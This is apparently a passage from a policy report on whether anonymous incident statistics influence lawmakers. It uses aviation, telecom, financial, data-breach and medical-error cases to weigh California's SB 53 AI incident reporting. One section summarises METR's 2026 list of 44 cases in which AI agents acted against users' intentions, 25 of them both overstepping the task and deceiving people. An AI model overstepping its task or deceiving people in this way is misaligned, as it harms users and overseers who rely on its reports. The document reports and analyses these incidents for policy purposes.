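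A House committee held a hearing nine days later. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, distanced himself from the remark about airlines and promised a de-identified version of the data. Committee members pointed out that NASA itself had described the data as mentioning specific airlines only a few times (House Science and Technology Committee's *Committee Members Urge NASA to Speed Release of Air Safety Survey Data*).

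The leaked comparison was less alarming than it sounded, at least for bird strikes. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2009), a report by Congress's investigative arm, explains that NASA asked about every strike, while the FAA required pilots to report only those that caused significant damage. NASA's count was therefore bound to be higher, but the public could not have known this from the leak.

NASA published a first version of the airline pilots' responses on December 31, 2007, and a fuller one nine months later. The National Research Council's *The Redacted Data and Their Limitations* describes what NASA changed in the responses.

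| Information | December 2007 | September 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the interview | Year only | Year only |
| Number of flights the pilot had made | Missing from most responses | Five bands |
| Aircraft | Four size groups | 34 types |
| Unusually high counts of an event | Replaced with a lower number | Unchanged |
| One pilot's answers to different questions | Linked by a random number | Split among separate files, each in a different order |

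Analysts could still calculate how often each kind of event happened per flight or per hour in a given year, and compare some types of aircraft. But they could not see whether bird strikes rose in summer, tell whether a new safety procedure had made a difference within months, or calculate exact rates for domestic and international flights separately. In the second version, shuffling the files kept readers from piecing together one pilot's answers, but it also kept analysts from spotting a pilot who had given absurd answers to many questions.

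The National Research Council concluded that NASA could easily have published more totals, such as the hours flown by different groups of pilots, without endangering anyone's privacy. It advised against using the public data to calculate any rates or trends, partly because of the redactions. Many answers were also implausibly high, and the sample included too many pilots of large aircraft, according to the Council's summary.

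Jon Krosnick, who had led the design of the survey's methods, blamed the redactions. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *No Space for Aviation Safety at NASA*, he said that NASA had removed the information analysts needed to correct for double counting, which happens when a pilot and a co-pilot both report the same event, such as a bird strike. The redactions did make this harder, but the interviewers had never asked pilots to link an event to a particular flight, because the designers wanted to protect the pilots. GAO noted that double reports need not matter for some purposes, such as measuring how often an individual pilot experiences an event.

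The Coalition for an Airline Passengers' Bill of Rights, a campaign group, turned the released airline responses into a spreadsheet, hoping to put pressure on the FAA and the airlines, according to AVweb's *Airline Passenger Group Crunches NASA Study Data*. In February 2008 the House committee asked GAO to analyze the interviews because NASA would not (Claims Journal, 2008). GAO's report the following year assessed how NASA had designed and run the survey, but did not estimate how dangerous flying was. Congress therefore responded much more to the secrecy and the survey itself than to what the pilots had reported.

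GAO thought it unlikely that anyone could identify an airline pilot even from the unredacted responses. It saw a greater risk for private pilots, because very few people fly some types of aircraft. AI developers face the same risk because there are so few of them. NASA could have avoided most of the problem by analyzing the full data itself and publishing detailed totals, since 26,000 responses can be divided many ways before any group becomes small. That would not work with only seven incidents, because every group would be small.

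### Two anonymous incidents among 44

In February and March 2026, METR, one of the nonprofits that later investigated the Hugging Face break-in, assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR selected 18 from its own tests and found 24 in developers' published documents, 21 from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. Companies in the assessment shared the other two anonymously.

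METR's introduction to the list doesn't describe those two incidents or make clear whether they came from the same company. With no other clues, each of the four companies has a 1/4 chance of being the source of a given incident. Some readers might suspect Google or Meta, because neither had supplied any of the public cases. Others might suspect Anthropic, because a company that publishes a lot may also share a lot in private. Both guesses are weak, so the anonymity seems to have held.

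Anonymity held partly because METR said so little about the two anonymous cases. It graded all 44 incidents for how far the agent had overstepped its task and how much it had deceived people, and its totals include those two. In 25 incidents the agent did both, and in none did an agent effectively disable monitoring or erase evidence from its logs. Legislators can use those figures, but nearly all the evidence behind them comes from METR's own tests and from companies that published under their own names. The offer of anonymity brought in only two cases, although METR approached just four companies over a short period. METR also warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

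### Fuller reports for a few readers

METR's assessment was a form of tiered access, in which some people see more than the public does. Its researchers examined confidential material and published general findings without revealing which company was behind the anonymous incidents. A state could require similar access by law, so that it would not depend on an invitation from the companies.

According to GAO, the Census Bureau and the National Center for Health Statistics have let outside researchers work with very sensitive raw data on individuals. Agencies can require researchers to obtain clearance and sign nondisclosure agreements, with stiff penalties for violations. They may also restrict where researchers analyze the data and what they publish. The health statistics center, for example, may withhold counts based on fewer than five people.

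A cleared researcher could read all seven AI incident reports and find that four developers had made the same mistake. The researcher could publish that finding without naming the developers, and a legislator could write a rule against the mistake. Cal OES could do the same analysis, but an outside researcher could also say publicly if the agency's summary left out something important.

SB 53 provides only part of this. Cal OES may pass incident reports to legislators and other officials, but the text Counsel Stack reproduces does not list outside researchers among the recipients. Legislators who receive a report can question the company and draft a bill, but they may struggle to persuade colleagues and voters with evidence they can't share.

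Incident reports may also contain too little detail for serious research. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR urged companies to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. It wanted them to be able to run the models involved and analyze the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A developer's "short and plain statement" to Cal OES would give researchers far less than that.

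Whoever grants access also decides which researchers to admit. Companies can decline to invite a critic, a worry METR raised when it wrote about OpenAI. A state program would avoid that problem, but if Cal OES chose the researchers, it would have a conflict of interest, because outsiders would also want to examine how well Cal OES had handled the reports.

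## Have anonymous totals ever moved lawmakers?

Anonymous totals have moved lawmakers, but the clearest example is a one-time estimate by a prominent committee, not an annual count. Laws are hard to trace to any of the routine reports that most resemble California's. Legislators who act on such incidents tend to cite cases their voters already know by name.

### Europe's telecom outages

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, has published an anonymous summary of telephone and internet outages every year since 2012. Telecom companies report significant incidents to their national regulators, which send ENISA a summary of the largest ones. ENISA does not name the company or the country. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) counts 188 incidents, the most in any year so far. System failures caused 60 percent of them and malicious actions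 8 percent. The report also gives the "user hours" lost, which is the number of customers affected by each incident multiplied by its length. An outage that cuts off 10,000 people for three hours counts as 30,000 user hours.

User hours lost fell from 3,906 million in 2023 to 1,743 million in 2024, and ENISA concluded that networks were probably becoming more resilient. But faulty software updates accounted for 2,731 million of those hours in 2023 and only 524 million in 2024. Without them, the total rose slightly, from about 1,175 million to 1,219 million, though these figures are approximate because one incident can have several causes. A few bad updates at large companies could explain most of the 2023 total, but readers of the summary cannot tell how many companies were involved. ENISA also gives two figures for failures by outside suppliers in 2023, 52 and 38, so the 65 failures in 2024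 were an increase of either 25 percent or about 70 percent.

ENISA calls incident reporting a "support tool for policymaking". An early test of that claim came in February 2013, when the European Commission proposed the first EU-wide cybersecurity law. The Commission already had ENISA's first annual total of 51 incidents, and it wanted to extend incident reporting from telecoms to sectors such as energy, banking and health.

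Much of the argument in the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2013) rests on named incidents. DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates browsers use to check a website's identity, had not reported that it had been hacked. The Dutch government responded by preparing a mandatory reporting system. A 2011 BlackBerry outage disrupted service for almost all of its 70 million users, but BlackBerry did not have to report the outage because the company was not a telecom operator.

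The Commission used ENISA's total to estimate what the new reporting duty would cost. ENISA expected telecom reports to rise tenfold the following year to about 510, equal to about 4 percent of the number of telecom providers (12,000). The Commission applied that rate to the 42,633 companies its proposal would cover and got about 1,700 reports a year. At €125 each for half a day's work, the reports would cost about €212,500 a year. This estimate helped the proposal a little by making the duty look cheap. ENISA's forecast was far too high, since it received only 79 reports for 2012, according to Tofan, Moulinos and Karsberg's *Impact evaluation on the implementation of Article 13a incident reporting scheme*.

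The Commission did use another anonymous total as evidence of a growing problem. It printed a chart of the rising number of incidents reported to US-CERT, an American government response team. It also complained that the lack of reliable data made evidence-based policy difficult. Two ENISA authors, quoted in SCL's *ENISA report on security and incident reporting*, had similarly complained that secrecy left policymakers "in the dark about frequency, impact and root causes". The shortage of totals was therefore an argument for the law, perhaps a stronger one than the existing totals.

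Regulators have made more use of the reports. Tofan and colleagues surveyed 22 national telecom regulators, and 87 percent said they used incident reporting to inform policy decisions, meaning improvements to their rules. But these regulators had the companies' own reports, so their answers support collecting reports more than publishing totals. The regulators did not commonly use the annual statistics to assess national risks, and most of the public did not know the scheme existed. The survey was also part of ENISA's evaluation of a scheme it had helped to run.

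Tofan and colleagues pointed out that ENISA's totals left out newer services such as messaging, and a 2018 EU law later extended incident reporting to services like WhatsApp. But the Commission had already described the same gap in 2013, with BlackBerry as its example, so the evaluation by Tofan and colleagues at most reminded lawmakers of it.

ENISA's statistics now also cover other sectors and have since become harder to interpret. In 2025 malicious actions overtook system failures as the leading cause of reported incidents. In CERT.at's *Incident Reporting* (2026), Otmar Lendl of Austria's computer emergency response team complained that ENISA had not explained why. Attacks may have increased, but EU countries were also introducing a new reporting law at different times. Austria's voluntary reports show a much higher share of malicious activity than its mandatory ones, so a change in who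 reports could produce the same jump. Lendl concluded that the figures were not "fit for decision making".

Lendl's proposed fixes would not require names. ENISA could, for example, chart each country's reports by the number of months since its new law took effect, without labeling the countries. Readers could see how much of a rise in reports the law itself had caused. Cal OES could do something similar if the Legislature widens California's definition of an incident.

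### Thousands of incidents at financial firms

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) produces much larger totals. Since January 2025 it has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major technology incidents within 24 hours of learning of them. Firms must then send an update within 72 hours and a final report, normally within another month. According to the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), firms reported 3,383 such incidents in 2025.

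The three supervisory authorities received reports of so many incidents that they could publish breakdowns by sector, cause, and number of customers and transactions affected. California probably can't do the same, because its few developers would be easy to identify. About half of the incidents reported to the authorities involved a system failure, and a third had effects in more than one country. Failures by suppliers and other third parties caused 29 percent. Legislators could use that figure when deciding whether to regulate those suppliers, although DORA already lets the authorities oversee the most critical ones.

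But the authorities warn that the number of incidents "per se is not a risk indicator". Many small banks share the same technology supplier, so one failure there can generate dozens of reports. In one sector the count was too high because one firm had applied the criteria differently for much of the year. The authorities also left out about 15 percent of the incidents firms had notified, because no final report had arrived by February 5, 2026. Some firms had entered dates in the field for the amount of money recovered.

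The authorities say firms' defenses may be working, since only 10 percent of the incidents were cybersecurity incidents. But the share would also be low if firms had failed to notice attacks, or if other kinds of failure were very common. Supervisors who write the annual report also have some interest in finding that the system they supervise is sound.

The report describes only two events in detail, and both were already public. One, a February 2025 outage at TARGET, the payment system run by Europe's central banks, delayed some salaries and pensions. The other was the April blackout in Spain and Portugal. The authorities attribute a third spike in reports to "two separate events affecting multiple entities" in May but describe neither, so a legislator who wanted to hold a hearing on them would not know whom to invite.

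The report's early readers included people who work in or for the industry. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, cited it when advising financial firms to get their incident reporting in order. *EU's First DORA Review Finds One-Third of Financial ICT Incidents Spread* (Sikder, 2026) covered it for a financial news site. No law or rule is known to have resulted from the report, but the authorities published it only in June 2026, too recently for a fair test.

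### Two channels in Australia

Australia offers a closer comparison because the public there learns of data breaches through both anonymous statistics and named cases. Since February 2018, many organizations have had to report serious breaches of personal information to the privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC). The OAIC regularly publishes the number of breaches, their causes and the industries concerned, without naming the organizations. But an organization must also tell the people affected, so a large breach soon becomes public under the company's name.

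On September 22, 2022, the phone company Optus announced a breach that exposed the data of almost 10 million people, more than a third of Australia's population. Parliament acted quickly after breaches at Medibank, a health insurer, and MyDeal, an online marketplace, became public in October.

| Date in 2022 | Event | Days after Optus's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| September 22 | Optus announces the breach | 0 |
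| October 26 | Government introduces a bill to raise penalties | 34 |
| November 9 | House of Representatives passes it | 48 |
| November 28 | Parliament completes passage | 67 |

Dreyfus (2022) announced in *Privacy Penalty Bill Passes House* that the bill raised the maximum penalty for serious or repeated privacy breaches from $2.22 million to at least $50 million. A company could face more if three times the benefit it had gained exceeded that amount. The OAIC (2022) welcomed the law, which also gave it greater powers to deal with breaches.

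Supporters of the bill began by naming companies that had been breached. The attorney-general cited the attacks on Optus, Medibank and MyDeal almost at once in his speech introducing it (Dreyfus, 2022, in *Privacy Legislation Amendment (Enforcement and Other Measures) Bill 2022*). A government colleague also cited them, adding that few Australians had escaped having some of their data accessed (Perrett, in the same source). The Parliament of Australia (2022), in its briefing for members, traced the bill to recent breaches, "especially the Optus data breach". InnovationAus' *Data breach penalty reforms get Senate committee green light* also describes the bill as a response to Optus.

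Some members may have quoted the OAIC's statistics later in the debate, but the figures would not have shown that the bill was urgent. In November, with the bill already before Parliament, the OAIC published its count for January to June 2022. It had received 396 reports, 14 percent fewer than in the previous six months. The Optus breach and a clinic's misdirected email each add one to the total, so the count can fall just before the worst breach in years.

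The companies' names were only part of the reason Parliament acted. Optus had lost the data of millions of voters, and a breach at a small company would hardly have moved Parliament, even if the company had been named. The proposal was also not new. According to Dreyfus, whose party had won power that May, the previous government had promised tougher penalties but never legislated them. The opposition did not dispute that privacy needed more protection, and its spokesman referred to thefts "in recent weeks" (Leeser, in *Privacy Legislation Amendment (Enforcement and Other Measures) Bill 2022*). Still, the promise had gone unfulfilled while the OAIC published its statistics for more than four years, and Parliament acted within ten weeks of a publicly named breach.

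The public may not have this second way of learning about California's incidents, because SB 53 requires developers to report them to the state but not to the people or companies their models have harmed. California's annual report might therefore be the public's only source of information, which the OAIC's anonymous statistics never were.

### *To Err Is Human*

The strongest case for anonymous totals comes from American hospitals. In November 1999 the Institute of Medicine, a respected adviser to the government, released *To Err Is Human*, a committee report estimating that medical errors in hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year. The report did not attribute those deaths to any named hospital. Lucian Leape and Donald Berwick recalled in *Five Years After To Err Is Human* (2005) that Congress began hearings within two weeks, and that President Bill Clinton ordered a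 government-wide study of the report's recommendations. Congress later provided $50 million a year for research on patient safety. The hearings and the money very probably would not have come when they did without the report, so it meets the test for setting an agenda.

The committee had not counted incident reports. It extrapolated from two studies in which doctors reviewed samples of hospital records. The higher figure came from a study in New York, which found that treatment had injured patients in 3.7 percent of admissions. Of those injuries, 13.6 percent led to death and 58 percent were preventable. American hospitals had about 33.6 million admissions in 1997, so

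33,600,000 × 0.037 × 0.136 × 0.58 ≈ 98,000

The last step assumes that fatal injuries were as preventable as the others, which may not be true, since many of the patients who died were already very ill. Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer tested this in *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (2001), published after Congress had held its hearings. They had doctors review deaths at veterans' hospitals and estimated that, with the best possible care, only about 0.5 percent of the patients who died would have lived another three months or more in good cognitive health.

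The size of the estimate mattered, and the committee made it easy to grasp by noting that even the lower figure exceeded the annual deaths from car accidents, breast cancer or AIDS. But a large estimate and a vivid comparison had not been enough before. The New York results had been public since 1991. In 1994 Leape, who had worked on that study, used them to estimate that injuries from treatment contributed to 180,000 deaths a year, the equivalent of three jumbo jet crashes every two days. That estimate was larger and the comparison at least as vivid, but Congress did not respond similarly.

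Unlike Leape's article, the 1999 report came from a committee with the standing to advise Congress, and it gave legislators something to vote on. The report proposed a national center for patient safety with its own budget, mandatory reporting of the most serious harm, and voluntary, confidential reporting of lesser errors. It also set a goal of halving errors within five years.

The report opened by naming three patients whose cases had already been in the news, so it was not entirely anonymous. Betsy Lehman, a health reporter at The Boston Globe, had died of a chemotherapy overdose. Surgeons had amputated Willie King's wrong leg. Ben Kolb, aged eight, had died after a drug mix-up during minor surgery. Legislators therefore had specific examples of medical errors as well as an estimate of how common they were.

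Congress adopted only some of the committee's remedies. It never created the nationwide mandatory reporting system that the committee wanted for serious harm. The law it eventually passed, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, set up voluntary reporting and kept the reports confidential. An anonymous total had put medical errors on the agenda, but hospitals and doctors still strongly influenced the resulting law.

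Something similar happened in Britain. In *An Organisation with a Memory* (2000), an expert group under England's chief medical officer, Liam Donaldson, estimated that about 850,000 harmful incidents a year occurred in the country's public hospitals. The government created a National Patient Safety Agency the following year. This case is weaker evidence because the health department had commissioned the report, so the problem was already on its agenda.

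A routine annual count has few of these advantages. The Institute of Medicine published its estimate once, as a new finding, while an agency publishes its count every year whether or not anything has changed. SB 53 also does not require Cal OES to propose remedies in its annual report. Cal OES could still have a respected outside panel present the figures with recommendations, but with only a few incidents, the panel would have no number as large as 98,000.

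### Pilots' reports without the pilots

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System publishes individual reports with identities removed. Since 1976 NASA has collected voluntary reports for the FAA from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. NASA runs the system because few pilots would admit a mistake to the agency that can suspend their license. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, except when they concern accidents or crimes. It also normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

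NASA's analysts read each report soon after it arrives and may call the pilot for more detail. They then remove the part of the form with the pilot's name and contact details and return it to the pilot as a receipt, so NASA cannot later reveal who wrote the report. They also remove airlines' names and replace exact dates and times with the month and a broad part of the day. The public database usually keeps the airport, the type of aircraft and the pilot's own account. At a busy airport, these details are fairly unlikely to identify the pilot, because hundreds of crews could fit the description.

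Most of the system's influence doesn't involve lawmakers. If several pilots misread the same runway sign, NASA can alert the airport or the FAA, which can replace the sign. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter, *Callback*, in which pilots read about each other's mistakes. Researchers search the database for patterns, but NASA warns them that it, like the FDA's database, cannot be used to measure how common an event is.

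In August 2023 The New York Times used the database for a political story, *Airline Close Calls Happen Far More Often Than Previously Known*. Sydney Ember and Emily Steel found about 300 accounts of near-collisions involving commercial airlines in the latest 12 months of data. The number had more than doubled in a decade, though they acknowledged that pilots might just be reporting more. They also obtained internal FAA records, which described at least 46 close calls in July alone and let them name airlines and airports. In San Francisco, for example, an American Airlines jet speeding down the runway had narrowly missed a Frontier plane.

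The political effect of the Times story is hard to separate from what was already happening. The FAA had held a safety summit in March, after near-collisions in New York and Austin, and the House had passed a major aviation bill in July. The story may have helped bring about a Senate subcommittee's November hearing on close calls, but the NASA figures were only part of the story, and the named incidents were easier for senators to ask about.

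The aviation bill that became law in May 2024 called for more technology to prevent runway collisions and more hiring of controllers. But it also added flights at Reagan National Airport, where nobody had yet counted the close encounters that pilots were reporting.

### Conditions drawn from a few famous cases

These cases suggest that an anonymous total can move lawmakers when the number is large, the victims are people voters can identify with, and someone with authority presents it along with a remedy. Recognizable cases also help, even if the total contains no names. California's first report is unlikely to contain a large number, so its influence would depend heavily on who takes it up and what they propose.

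The evidence for these conditions is thin. *To Err Is Human* met all of them, so its success does not show which were necessary. Leape's 1994 estimate is weak evidence that scale and comparison were not enough, because Congress may have been more receptive in 1999 for reasons unrelated to the report. By then the Lehman, King and Kolb cases had made medical errors familiar to the public.

Famous cases are also a biased sample. People remember *To Err Is Human* because it worked, and they rarely write about an annual table that legislators ignored. Like the FDA's drug reports, a list of successes omits the cases in which nothing happened. It can also miss some successes, because a minister introducing a bill has good reason to mention Optus and little reason to mention a statistical report, even if officials used the report to draft the bill.

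A fairer test would start with the totals instead of the laws. Researchers could list every annual incident report that a group of agencies published over ten years, before checking what followed. They could then search hearings, bills and rules for mentions of each report, and compare the results with those for named incidents of similar severity in the same fields.
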